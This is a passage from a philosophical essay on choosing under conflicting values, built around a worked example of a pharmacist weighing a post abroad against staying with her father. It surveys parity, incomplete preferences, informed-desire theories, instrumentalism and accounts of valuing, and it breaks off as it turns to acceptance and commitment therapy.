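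If several options are admissible, Ruth can use a second-order value to choose among them. For example, she might be cautious and compare the lowest value that each option takes on any permissible weighting. This is 4.1 for the three-year post and 4.6 for staying, so she would stay. She uses caution only to choose among admissible options, and doesn't give it a weight alongside adventure and family. If caution left her with a tie, she could use another second-order value.

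This procedure can produce choices that no utility function fits. If Ruth could choose only between staying and the one-year post, both would be admissible, and she would take the one-year post out of caution, because it is never worth less than 5. If the three-year post is also available, the one-year post is no longer admissible and she stays. Adding an option that she doesn't take has changed her choice, which never happens to someone who maximises a single utility function with no ties. A critic would call this irrational. A defender of Levi could reply that Ruth has a reason to drop the one-year post, since it is no longer best on any balance of values she accepts.

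Levi doesn't regard permissible weightings as rival hypotheses, one of which is true, and he takes the same view of probabilities. He holds that George's judgement that rain is likely is neither true nor false, though it can be true or false that George makes that judgement. Someone who suspends judgement between two sets of probabilities therefore can't sensibly ask how likely each is to be correct. If the same goes for weights, Ruth has no grounds for averaging hers to 0.45, and the learning model's conclusion that she should stay is unsupported.

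### The small-improvement argument

Perhaps Ruth simply finds the two options equally good. To test this, suppose the foreign hospital raises its offer by $1,000 a year. If the options had been equally good, the raise would settle the matter, but Ruth is as torn as before. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced an argument based on this kind of case, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets it out in steps. Applied to Ruth, it runs as follows:

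1. The post is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. The post with the raise is better than the post without it.
3. The post with the raise is not better than staying.
4. Therefore, the post and staying are not equally good, because anything better than the post would then also be better than staying.

None of the three usual relations holds between the options. If the premises describe Ruth's preferences, they violate completeness.

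Ruth's range of weights produces this pattern. If the raise adds 0.1 to the value of the post at every weight, the ranking switches at a weight of about 0.445 instead of 0.455, which is still well inside her range. An improvement would have to add more than 1.7 to make the post better on every permissible weighting. So the argument implies that a small raise doesn't settle the question, but it leaves open that a larger one could.

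Few people would dispute the second premise. The philosopher Donald Regan questions the others, because the post may be slightly better or slightly worse without Ruth being able to tell. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an implausible explanation. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not the coffee. She has all the relevant information, and it is unclear what further fact about her own taste could be hidden from her.

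Chang recognises that this reply works less well for careers, since people can be wrong about which life would suit them. She therefore describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members have positive evidence for this judgement and aren't merely failing to find a difference. If judgements like theirs are common, someone who thinks they are all mistaken has to explain why people keep making the same mistake. But Regan's doubt applies more to Ruth than to the committee, because she is judging three years she hasn't lived yet.

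Chang also has a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. The post is better than staying if its salary is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. If a single dollar can never turn a worse option into a better one, the post must be neither better nor worse at some salary in between. It can't be equally good there, because fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

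Chang's argument looks like the ancient paradox in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so that nobody is ever bald, though she denies that it has the same flaw. But *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the original argument can't distinguish options that don't compare from options for which "better" is too vague to apply clearly.

### Ignorance, incomparability and parity

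If Ruth just doesn't know her ranking, she has a reason to go on reflecting unless the contemplation cost is too high. If "better" is vague, there may be nothing more for her to find out. If the options are *incomparable*, no relation of value holds between them. Many philosophers, including Chang, believe that reason can't justify choosing one incomparable option over another.

Chang proposes instead that such options may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would mistake equally good things for incomparable ones. She suggests that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may be making a similar mistake about options that are on a par.

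Chang argues for a fourth relation by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. A long series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing from the last by a small change in one respect. Chang argues that so small a change can't turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. Michelangelo is therefore comparable with Mozart too, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth must hold.

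In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Ruth's figures also give reason to doubt it. If the post gets worse by small steps, she can't rank it against staying until it has lost more than 1.6. Staying is then better on every permissible weighting, so one small step has changed an unranked pair into a ranked one. Anyone who thinks that a range of weights describes Ruth correctly, and that unranked options are incomparable, will reject Chang's claim about small changes.

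In later work, Chang explains how Ruth could choose rationally between options on a par. When reasons independent of her will don't settle the choice, she can commit to one option, and the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Ruth might commit to being the daughter who stays, and her father's company would then be a stronger reason to stay than it was before. But if the post were clearly better, committing to stay wouldn't make staying the rational choice.

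The commitment might narrow Ruth's range of weights from 0.3–0.6 to 0.3–0.4. Staying is then better at every permissible weight, since even at 0.4 it is worth 5.4 and the post 4.8. She now has a settled ranking that reflection before the commitment could not have revealed.

It is less clear how committing differs from just picking. If Ruth could withdraw her commitment tomorrow, the reason it created would be no firmer than her mood. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who draws on Chang in *On the limits of idealized values*, also thinks that some choices create values instead of conforming to them. He admits that he has no worked-out account of such choices, but points out that people aren't indifferent when they make them, whereas they are when they pick one of two identical tins.

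### Representing Ruth with a set of utility functions

Decision theorists can describe Ruth without pretending that she has a ranking. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that a single utility function can respect every preference of someone whose preferences are incomplete. But this function also ranks the pairs that she leaves unranked, so nobody could work out her preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of functions. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy independence, transitivity and a form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that:

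L is at least as good as M for her if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function *u* in 𝒰.

Ruth's set has one function for each weight from 0.3 to 0.6. All of them rank the post with the raise above the post without it, so she prefers the post with the raise. Some rank the post above staying and others rank it below, so she has no preference between those two. Complete preferences are the special case in which all the functions in the set are the same except for their scale and zero point.

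This is a good answer to the charge that expected-utility theory can't represent unresolved conflict. But the set doesn't determine what Ruth should choose. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, defend a rule like the one Wedgwood describes, under which she may go or stay. Using a set also means that Ruth has to supply two figures instead of the one she couldn't supply. She would find it as hard to explain why 0.3 is acceptable and 0.299 isn't as to explain why 0.45 is exactly right.

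Chang thinks that incomplete rankings leave out some attitudes a rational person can have. The same set of functions would describe Ruth whether she considered her options incomparable, considered them on a par, or had a definite ranking but had ruled out only the weights below 0.3 and above 0.6. The set shows which comparisons she is prepared to make, but not why she makes no others.

### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

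Some economists would say that Ruth must have a complete ranking because she has to answer the letter. If the penalty for not choosing is bad enough, she will choose something, and her choice reveals her preference. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, discusses the economist Michael Mandler's objection that this defence of completeness treats preferences as choices, whereas the money-pump defence of transitivity treats them as judgements about what would make a person better off. A forced choice doesn't show that Ruth judges the option she takes to be better. Mandler concludes that no single meaning of "preference" supports both axioms.

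A more practical argument for completeness is that someone could take advantage of Ruth if her ranking is incomplete. Suppose she has accepted the post with the raise. Her old hospital offers to take her back, and since she doesn't rank the post with the raise above staying, she may agree. The foreign hospital then offers her the post again, but without the raise. She doesn't rank staying above that either, so she may agree once more. She would then have lost $1,000 a year, although she never took an option she ranked below the alternative.

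A person with circular preferences wants to make each trade that ruins her. Ruth is only rationally permitted to make hers, so a swindler couldn't count on her cooperation. Still, a theory of rationality that permits her to give up $1,000 a year for nothing seems incomplete.

Ruth has several ways to avoid the loss. She could keep what she has unless she prefers the offer. Under this policy, she would never give up the post with the raise. Mandler has defended a policy of this kind. Its drawback is that the post she ends up with depends on the one she happened to start with.

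Alternatively, she could refuse any option worse than one she has already given up. She could then go back to her old hospital but would have to turn down the post without the raise. Some philosophers object that only the future should matter to a rational agent. A colleague with the same values who had never been offered the raise could accept the post, even though she and Ruth would be choosing between the same two futures. Ruth could answer that her earlier choice was part of a plan, and that abandoning it now would leave her worse off than a plan she could have followed.

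If Ruth knows which offers are coming, she can compare whole plans at the start. Keeping the post with the raise is better than trading twice, however much weight she gives adventure, so she rules out trading twice and carries out one of the other plans. If that plan is best on one of her permissible weightings, her choices will look like those of someone who had that weighting all along. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason for her to make her choices consistent over time, but it isn't evidence that she had a complete ranking before she began, and it doesn't determine which weighting she should act on.

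### Looking for an option that is better on every value

Ruth wouldn't need a weighting if she found another option that was best on both values, like the research project she could run from home. If her father would enjoy coming with her, taking the post and bringing him might score 9 for adventure and 8 for family. Both scores are higher than those for staying. Compared with taking the post without him, the family score is higher and the adventure score is no lower.

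London and Mohseni's dilemma theorem shows only that refinement may reveal such an option, and there is reason to expect that it often won't. They apply the reflection principle to each value separately, so Ruth's present family score of 2 for the post must equal the average score she expects across its versions. If thinking doesn't change that average and no version scores below 0, a version scoring 8 can have had at most a one in four chance of being the one she would choose. If she finds such a version, she must either have been overlooking an unlikely arrangement or have misjudged the post as a whole.

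Many conflicts also remain however finely the options are described. If Ruth's father won't travel, every month she spends abroad is a month away from him. Going for half the time might score 6 for adventure and 4.5 for family, and other ways of dividing the three years would fall elsewhere between the two original options. Ruth has more options to choose from, but she still has to decide how much each value matters.

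### What a fully informed adviser would want for her

Ruth may have a range of weights only because she hasn't reflected under good enough conditions. Several philosophers define what is good for a person by what she would want under ideal conditions. On this view, if ideal reflection would lead Ruth to a single weight, such as 0.5, that weight would determine what is good for her, even if she never reached it.

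Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires by what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which needs no therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody praising, threatening or preaching to her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process or would result from it. Suppose Ruth wants to live abroad only because she envied a school friend who did. If the friend was miserable there, Ruth's wish might fade as she kept picturing her friend's life.

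Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how other versions came to require more. A person's current wants can't define her good, since she may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So the theorist supposes that she has full information about every life open to her, then that she can understand it, and then that she has experienced those lives. This idealised person may have little in common with the actual one. For example, a labourer's informed counterpart who has learned the joy of proving theorems may want to spend his evenings on mathematics, which would do the labourer no good.

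Peter Railton therefore takes Ruth's good to be what a fully informed and rational Ruth, considering the position of her actual, uninformed self, would want that self to want or pursue. Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't say how this adviser should adapt her own desires to someone so different. If we require her to be benevolent, we assume we already know what it is to promote Ruth's good, which the theory was meant to explain.

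David Enoch asks the more basic question of why these philosophers idealise at all. People fix a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if Ruth's desires make things good for her, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to track. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives a person a more accurate idea of the option she is responding to. If she would love pineapple but has never tasted it, her indifference to it is not a response to its taste. This gives Ruth a good reason to find out what the post would be like, but it doesn't show that everyone who knows what an option is like has only one rational response to it.

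### When the order of reflection matters

One fully informed version of Ruth might live among people who have moved abroad, then nurse a dying parent, and end up giving adventure a weight of 0.35. Another might have the same experiences in the opposite order and end up at 0.55. Although both have the same information, the first would advise the actual Ruth to stay and the second would advise her to go.

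Sobel gave an early version of this objection in 1994. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two kinds of adviser in Sobel's argument. A serial adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so her memories affect how each later life seems to her. An adviser with amnesia forgets each life before beginning the next. Her verdicts may differ from one life to another, and the theory needs a way to combine them.

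Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone who could appreciate both from the inside would have to change so completely that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives, so an adviser can take account of the kind of person she wants to become.

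Carlsmith thinks the problem goes beyond the order of experiences. People's values often depend on whom they happened to meet and what they read, and more information wouldn't necessarily remove that dependence. Even after learning everything, a person would have to resolve conflicts between her desires, and the facts might not determine how. Shemmer's example of an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion fits this worry, because an equally informed adviser could remain an unbeliever.

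One reply is to control for the order in which someone experiences different lives. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which she cleanses her palate between flavours and tries them in different orders. But Norlin reports Rosati's point that living a life changes a person's tastes, unlike eating liquorice ice cream. Someone who has nursed a parent can't remove the effects of that experience before trying another life. According to Gwern's summary, Anton Tupa argues that an adviser needn't live the lives at all, because she could judge them from a complete description. This would remove the effects of living them in a particular order, though the order in which she read the descriptions might still influence her.

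Another reply, which Norlin suggests, is to imagine an adviser who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, rather than those they would have with complete information and unlimited intelligence. He accepts that the evidence may narrow these preferences only to a range. Requiring less information makes an adviser much easier to imagine, but the order in which the person receives it matters just as much. Ruth's view could still depend on whether she talked first to her sister or to a colleague abroad.

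Carlsmith also considers whether reflecting in different orders would lead to the same answer if it went on for long enough, but he gives no argument that it would, and nobody can run the experiment. He also suggests tolerating some disagreement. Hardly any of a person's possible informed selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so the theory can still imply that doing so would be a mistake for her. A commenter on Gwern's summary proposes that two lives are incomparable if some informed selves recommend one and others recommend the other.

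Ruth's set of utility functions would then have a new source, the places where ideal reflection might end, with one function for each. One option is better for her than another if all her informed selves prefer it, and options they disagree about remain unranked. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use a similar test for actual choices, as Fumagalli explains. They count one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, even when irrelevant circumstances change.

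The test works well for options that nearly every version of Ruth would reject. It is least helpful for the question she is asking, because her informed selves at 0.35 and 0.55 disagree about it. Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealised selves are only candidate advisers, and that the person has to choose which to listen to.

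## Values as guides to action in the philosophy of action

Ruth's informed selves agree on the facts but disagree about how much adventure and family matter, so she can't settle her choice by finding the best means to an end. According to *instrumentalism*, people can reason about the means to their ends but not about the ends themselves, except to ask how pursuing one end would affect the others. Critics argue that people reason about their ends all the time. Some also hold that values shape a decision before the person has anything to rank, in a way that a utility function can't explain.

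### Reasoning only about means

David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On his view, people use reason to find out what is true, while their passions supply their aims. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, contrasts Hume with Plato in the language of decision theory. For Hume, we can use reason to calculate probabilities and expected utilities, whatever our initial values are. For Plato, we also use reason to settle those values. Ruth has assigned 50 to staying and 80 to a life abroad in which she thrives. If Hume is right, she can use reason to calculate expected utilities from these figures, but not to settle the figures themselves.

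Scepticism about objective values doesn't lead directly to instrumentalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out. The rule that one should take the means necessary to one's ends is itself a norm, and it applies even to people who don't care about following it. Anyone who thinks the scientific picture of the world has no place for norms about ends must explain why it has a place for this norm about means. Hume may have rejected both kinds of norm.

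Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defends the view by giving a demanding account of what it is to have an end. A person desires something if calmly picturing it, fully and vividly, would please her more than picturing its absence. Such a desire needn't be for pleasure, since someone can enjoy the thought of flowers growing on her own grave. It is rational to do whatever one believes would best fulfil one's desires, and a desire's content does not make it more or less rational. Someone who really wanted to own a saucer of mud ought to get one, provided nothing else she wanted was at stake.

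Fehige argues from an account of welfare that it is rational to do what one believes would best fulfil one's desires. If somebody throws away a dead writer's last manuscript, he harms her, although she will never know. So a person's good consists in getting what she wants, which includes pleasure but isn't limited to it. And it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself. However, this argument stretches the idea of welfare. If Ruth stays for her father's sake and is miserable for three years, Fehige must say that staying was best for her, provided she wanted his happiness strongly enough.

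On Fehige's account, Ruth can still be wrong about her ends. She may have said for years that she wanted to live abroad, then imagine an ordinary Tuesday evening there and discover that she doesn't want it, much as in the learning model. She can also have reason to change a desire, but only if the change would lead to more fulfilled desires overall, as when someone gives up longing for a person who will never love him. Fehige approvingly quotes Epictetus's advice to want things to happen as they do happen. He allows that changing one's desires can be painful and expensive. But if Ruth could painlessly come to want whatever was easiest to get, he would have to recommend it.

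### Deciding what an end amounts to

Aristotle said that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai challenged this in *Deliberation Is of Ends*. To choose between two means to the same end, a person often has to consider how each would affect her other ends. If Ruth wants more interesting work, she could get it by taking the post or by retraining at home. The post would take her away from her father, and retraining would use up her savings, so she has to ask how much each of these matters. An instrumentalist can accept much of this, because Fehige also tells people to consider all their desires. But the instrumentalist would add that Ruth is only finding out how strong each desire is.

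David Wiggins raised a harder problem for instrumentalism in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, which is that people often begin with an end too vague for them to look for means to it. Ruth wants a good life abroad, but this might be a life of absorbing work with few ties, a life among close friends in a language she speaks well, or one that her father could share every summer. Each of these is a proposal about what would count as a good life abroad, rather than a means to one, as a visa is. Ruth has to compare the proposals with what she could actually have, and in doing so she may revise her idea of what she was looking for.

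She skipped this step in her earlier calculation. She gave herself a 0.4 chance of thriving abroad, but she can't estimate that chance or the value of thriving until she has some idea of what thriving would be. The refinement model comes closer, because it lets her divide an option into versions and value each. Wiggins is concerned with how she arrives at those valuations when she has only a vague end to go on.

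Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. A person specifies an end by adding details, such as where, when, how or with whom she will pursue it, so that achieving the specified end is a way of achieving the original. She should choose the specification that makes her ends as a whole most coherent. If Ruth wants both to live abroad and to be a good daughter, she might specify the second as being with her father whenever he is seriously ill. She keeps both ends and now knows when one should take priority over the other. But coherence alone can't show that this specification is right, since she could also make her ends fit together by expecting very little of a good daughter.

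Fehige discusses Richardson's example of a politician who plans to impress voters by helping homeless people. As the politician thinks about their condition, it appals him, and his plan to use them disgusts him. He ends up wanting to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson thinks the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating. Fehige replies that the politician has discovered an end he already had, and asks in what sense someone ever wanted a thing if he would stop wanting it as soon as he looked at it harder.

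This reply is convincing when the object of a desire is definite, such as a particular bicycle, but less so when the end is vague, because the person has nothing definite to picture until they specify it. Fehige could tell Ruth to picture each version of a life abroad and see which pleases her most. But suppose she is most pleased by a life in which nobody asks anything of her, but doesn't think it would be a good life. Fehige can count her disapproval only if it makes picturing that life less pleasant, whereas Ruth might reasonably think it is a reason to distrust the pleasure.

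One can accept specification and still keep some of what attracts people to instrumentalism. Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons must depend on what already motivates her, but he counted deciding what would make for an entertaining evening as part of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's argument that people who act for a reason almost always have a "calculative" reason, namely that what they are doing is a step towards finishing something. The step can be a means to the end, like buying watercress to make a salad, or a part of it, like chopping the nuts. Vogler allows that people also have other kinds of reasons. Her account explains why means and ends seem so central to action, but Ruth, unlike a cook with a recipe, is still working out what she wants to make.

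### Acquiring new ends

People can also reason their way to ends they didn't have before. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz calls an end *maieutic*, after the Greek word for midwifery, if one achieves it by acquiring other ends. When Ruth left school, she wanted to settle on a career. She chose pharmacy partly because she needed to choose something, and came to care about her patients for their own sake. She had a reason to become someone who cares about them, even though she doesn't look after them as a means of having a career.

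An instrumentalist can accept this too, since Ruth's reason came from an end she already had. Schmidtz therefore shows that means-end reasoning can lead to new final ends. But her wish for a career doesn't determine which career she should choose if several would satisfy it.

In *Practical Induction*, Elijah Millgram argues that people learn from experience what matters. In practical induction, someone finds several particular things worthwhile and concludes that things of that kind are worth pursuing, much as in ordinary induction she draws a general conclusion from several observed cases. Pleasure and displeasure serve as evidence, though they can mislead. Suppose Ruth teaches some trainees only because a colleague is ill. She finds the first three sessions absorbing and concludes that teaching should have a place in her life. She had no earlier wish to teach, so she couldn't have derived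 this conclusion from one. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration concerns people who go further and work towards values they can't yet fully appreciate.

Millgram thinks people need to learn in this way because the world is full of surprises that make their existing aims obsolete. Fehige answers that we can ask how a person would have felt about the new thing if she had vividly imagined it beforehand, however difficult that would have been. This preserves his definition of desire but doesn't help Ruth much, because if she couldn't have imagined how teaching would feel, she had to teach to find out. Fehige and Millgram then agree on what she should do but disagree about whether she had the end all along. A few good sessions can't settle this, since they would be just as good if her interest in teaching had begun with them.

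### How valuing differs from preferring

If reflection shapes ends as well as means, it matters what it is to value something. Watson distinguishes what a person values from what she most strongly desires. He imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives the injury no positive value at all, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Watson makes the same point with two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but celibacy is better, so he gives something up. The other thinks his desires are the devil's work, so by his own standards he loses nothing.

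One of Watson's examples could be about Ruth. A person may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family only because of her upbringing, not because she now judges that she owes it to them to stay. Her guilt, however strong, wouldn't then express her values. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as making up a good and defensible life. He doesn't think second-order desires can play this role, because a person may care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as about which of her other desires does.

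This distinction is a problem for anyone who infers Ruth's utilities from her behaviour, since those utilities might measure the strength of her guilt. But it doesn't exclude a utility function for her values. A decision theorist could agree with Watson that to value states of affairs is to rank them by their worth, and that a person's values combine with her beliefs and probabilities to yield a judgement about what to do.

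Valuing something may also differ from judging it to be good. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports that Watson later accepted that he had conflated the two. Ruth can think that the Icelandic sagas are great literature without having any interest in reading them. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, explains the difference by treating valuing as a kind of policy. A person recognises many goods but values only those she has a policy of treating as justifying considerations when she decides what to do. On this view, Ruth's valuing her father's company consists in a standing commitment to give it weight in her decisions.

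Policies can conflict with a person's current ranking. Bratman imagines someone who likes wine with dinner but also likes to work afterwards. She ranks one glass above two as a general pattern, but during dinner she ranks two above one, just this once. Bratman argues that it can be rational for her to stop at one. Her policy of having one glass organises her thought and action over time, so it has a better claim to represent where she stands than an attitude that concerns only this evening. She also knows that she would regret the second glass. Similarly, Ruth may rank the post first for an hour after an exciting call from her future colleagues, but that ranking needn't express what she values.

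For Bratman, a present ranking normally overrides an old policy, and someone who distrusts how she formed a policy has no reason to presume in its favour. This matters to Ruth because her idea of herself as a person who will one day live abroad is also a long-standing policy. On Bratman's account, she should take the policy seriously, but she still has to decide whether she trusts her younger self, who formed it.

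### Emotions, norms and scrutiny

Valuing can seem to require emotions as well as a policy. Samuel Scheffler sets four conditions for valuing something for its own sake, which Kubala illustrates with opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile. She is prone to emotions about it, such as disappointment when a performance is cancelled. She experiences those emotions as appropriate. And she treats facts about opera as reasons when she decides what to do. Preferring an evening at the opera to an evening at home requires much less.

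Kubala doubts that valuing something requires believing it is worthwhile. He describes Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European Cup while living in Munich. Rafael follows the German players, watches the matches in pubs and is upset when Spain scores in the final. He thinks his reactions fit what happens on the pitch, but he still says no when somebody asks whether football is worthwhile. Perhaps he only values the excitement of the tournament, but Kubala suggests we could test this by seeing whether he keeps watching after it ends. If Kubala is right, Ruth can't discover all her values by asking herself what she believes is worthwhile, and she should also notice what upsets her.

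Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, emphasises that people value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting and admiring them. Each way has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. Piper (1996), in *Making Sense of Value*, gives the example of parents who are proud of their children's achievements but indifferent when the children are in danger. Such parents don't love their children, however strong their pride. For Anderson, people value most states of affairs only because they care about the people, animals and things involved. Ruth, for example, loves her father and so wants him not to be lonely. A utility function assigns a number to the outcome in which he isn't lonely, but doesn't represent the love that explains the number.

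Anderson also holds that a person can value something in a particular way only where social norms exist for expressing it. Piper thinks this is too strong. She describes an advertisement in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and gives her what looks like a ring box, but it contains a clown-shaped pin. He has expressed his affection badly, but he may still feel it. Anderson's requirement would also make it hard to explain how anyone could invent a new way of showing respect or love. Piper's objection doesn't affect the rest of the account. Ruth could love her father in a way that her neighbours wouldn't recognise, but if he made no difference to what she felt or did, it would be hard to say that she loved him.

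These accounts describe what it is to value something, but Ruth also wants to know whether to go on valuing what she does. Valerie Tiberius answers that people deliberating about a good life want to choose goals and values in a way that can bear their own scrutiny, given the features of themselves that they find important on reflection. Lenman, in *The Politics of the Self*, quotes C. I. Lewis's similar definition of consistency as not accepting now what one will later be unwilling to stand by. Ruth might reject a decision to stay if she could keep to it only by never thinking about the post again. This test doesn't require her to maximise anything, and both going and staying might pass it.

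### The argument from guidance

Together, these accounts support an argument that values guide people in a way that utility functions don't:

1. To compare options by expected utility, a person needs a list of options and a description of each outcome that includes whatever matters about it.
2. Her values settle much of this. Because of them, she treats some considerations as relevant and ignores others, and she thinks of some options and never thinks of others.
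3. A utility function ranks the options on the list by the outcomes as described. It doesn't settle what should be on the list or in the descriptions.
4. The function therefore records the result of this guidance and doesn't supply it.

For example, Ruth could move her father into the cheapest care home she can find and tell him on the morning he leaves. She has never thought of this as an option, and she didn't rule it out by calculating its expected utility. When she thinks about the post, she counts her sister's tiredness but not her neighbours' gossip. Someone who later fits a utility function to her choice will be using options and outcomes that she has already narrowed down in this way.

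The argument concerns how people reason, so the success of expected-utility theory in predicting choices doesn't answer it. Marrone (2024) notes in *Reasons, Actions, Expected Utility, Motivations* that someone can predict what a person will do without describing her mental processes. But many decision theorists never meant to describe those processes, so against them the argument shows only that their theory leaves something out.

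Another possible objection to the second premise is that values filter options only because people can't think of everything. Pollock points out in *Evaluative Cognition* that an agent could in principle do without goals by assigning a value to every possible state of the world and working out the best thing to do in each. But even if only 300 yes-or-no features of the world mattered, there would be about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Real agents therefore use their values twice, first to pick goals, which narrow the search for plans, and then to evaluate each plan with all its side effects.

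If values only narrowed the search, an agent with unlimited time could consider every option, including the care home, and reject the bad ones for their low utility. This objection weakens the part of the argument about options. It doesn't affect the part about considerations, because even an agent with unlimited time would need to know what makes one state of the world better than another.

### Adding what matters to the outcomes

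Decision theorists can reply by dividing outcomes more finely, as with Maurice. If Ruth cares how she treats her father, then "his being in a home after she deceived him" can be an outcome with its own utility.

A utility function can represent a person's values better than critics sometimes suggest. Watson describes two men who abstain from sex. A utility function that covers only "abstain" and "don't abstain" doesn't distinguish them, because both prefer to abstain. But we can ask each man to compare two lives of abstinence that are equally pleasant and holy, one with the desire for sex and one without it. The man who sees something good in sex may be sorry to lose the desire, while the other will be glad to be rid of it. With enough comparisons of this kind, a utility function can represent which considerations have weight for a person and which don't.

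The reply is less successful as an account of guidance, because the theory doesn't determine which details to add to a description. Ruth adds "after she deceived him" because she values honesty with her father. The richer description shows that her utility function can include this value, but she had to use the value to write the description.

### Constraints and priorities

Another way to include values is to let them restrict the choice. Ruth might remove every option that involves deceiving her father and maximise expected utility over the rest. This describes her thinking well, but it supports the argument that reflecting on values is more than determining a utility function, because the restriction doesn't come from that function.

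Suppose we replace the restriction with a large negative utility, such as −10,000 for deceiving him. A one in 10,000 chance of having to deceive him then lowers an option's expected utility by one unit, which seems sensible. But this also implies that Ruth should choose to deceive him for certain if she stands to gain more than 10,000 units. If she would refuse however much she stood to gain, no finite penalty represents her values correctly.

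With a *lexical priority*, Ruth would need no rate of exchange between her values. She would compare options by the more important value first and use the others only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. This violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function fits it. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that we can represent such preferences by giving each outcome an ordered list of numbers rather than one. The theory can therefore accommodate lexical priorities, but few people's values work like this. If Ruth gave lexical priority to her father's not dying alone, nothing else she cares about would ever affect her decisions. She could never go to the shops for something she merely wanted, because every trip slightly raises the risk that he dies alone.

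Real restrictions also have exceptions that people can't list in advance. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of later work by Bratman, gives the example of staying in a pizza place to kill time. That is a good plan unless the pizza is very bad, the place has failed a health inspection, or the music is annoying, and one can always think of more exceptions. Ruth might similarly decide never to deceive her father and then realise that she would hide a surprise party from him. She recognises the exception because she understands why honesty with him matters, and a list of constraints could include it only after she had recognised it.

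### Utility as a measure of valuing

Realists about utility can challenge the argument's conclusion. If utilities measure how much Ruth values things, and she chooses between the post and staying based on how much she values each, then what the function measures does guide her.

Pollock gives a reason to think that something like this must be true. Suppose 150 features of a situation matter to Ruth, and each can be present or absent. There are about 10⁴⁵ combinations, and no brain could store a ranking of them all. But if she has a value for each feature and usually adds the values together, she needs only a few hundred numbers. She can store the exceptions separately, such as vanilla ice cream being much less appealing after a dill pickle. She couldn't do the same with a ranking, because adding positions in a ranking is meaningless. Pollock concludes that people compute their preferences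 from stored values, which reverses the formalist's order of explanation.

His argument shows that people can't store a complete ranking, but not that they store numbers. Ruth might instead form a preference when she needs one, from a few rules and whatever she feels at the time. Exceptions like the dill pickle may also be common, since we saw that the value of Ruth's time with her father could depend on her job. If so, adding up separate values saves much less.

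Realism is still the best of the three replies. If Ruth has graded values of this kind, the argument is wrong that every utility function is a mere record, because hers would describe quantities she actually weighs. But these quantities can guide her only once she knows what she is weighing. She can give 80 to a life abroad in which she thrives only after she has decided what thriving there would be, so she can't use the 80 to decide it.

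## Values as chosen directions in clinical psychology

Therapists who practise acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT, pronounced "act") would start helping Ruth work out what thriving would be by asking what kind of person she wants to be, wherever she lives. ACT is a form of behaviour therapy that the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues began to develop around 1980. Therapists use it for problems including depression, anxiety, chronic pain and addiction. They mainly aim to help people do what matters to them even while feeling anxious or sad.

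ACT therapists call this ability *psychological flexibility*. They think it consists of six skills, which Engle (2017) describes in *A Comparison of ACT Values Procedures to Increase Valued Behaviors*. A person learns to accept unpleasant feelings, notice her thoughts without taking them literally, attend to the present, see herself as the observer of her experiences, clarify her values, and act on them. The main obstacle is *experiential avoidance*, trying to get rid of thoughts and feelings even when this interferes with what she cares about.

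### Values as qualities of action

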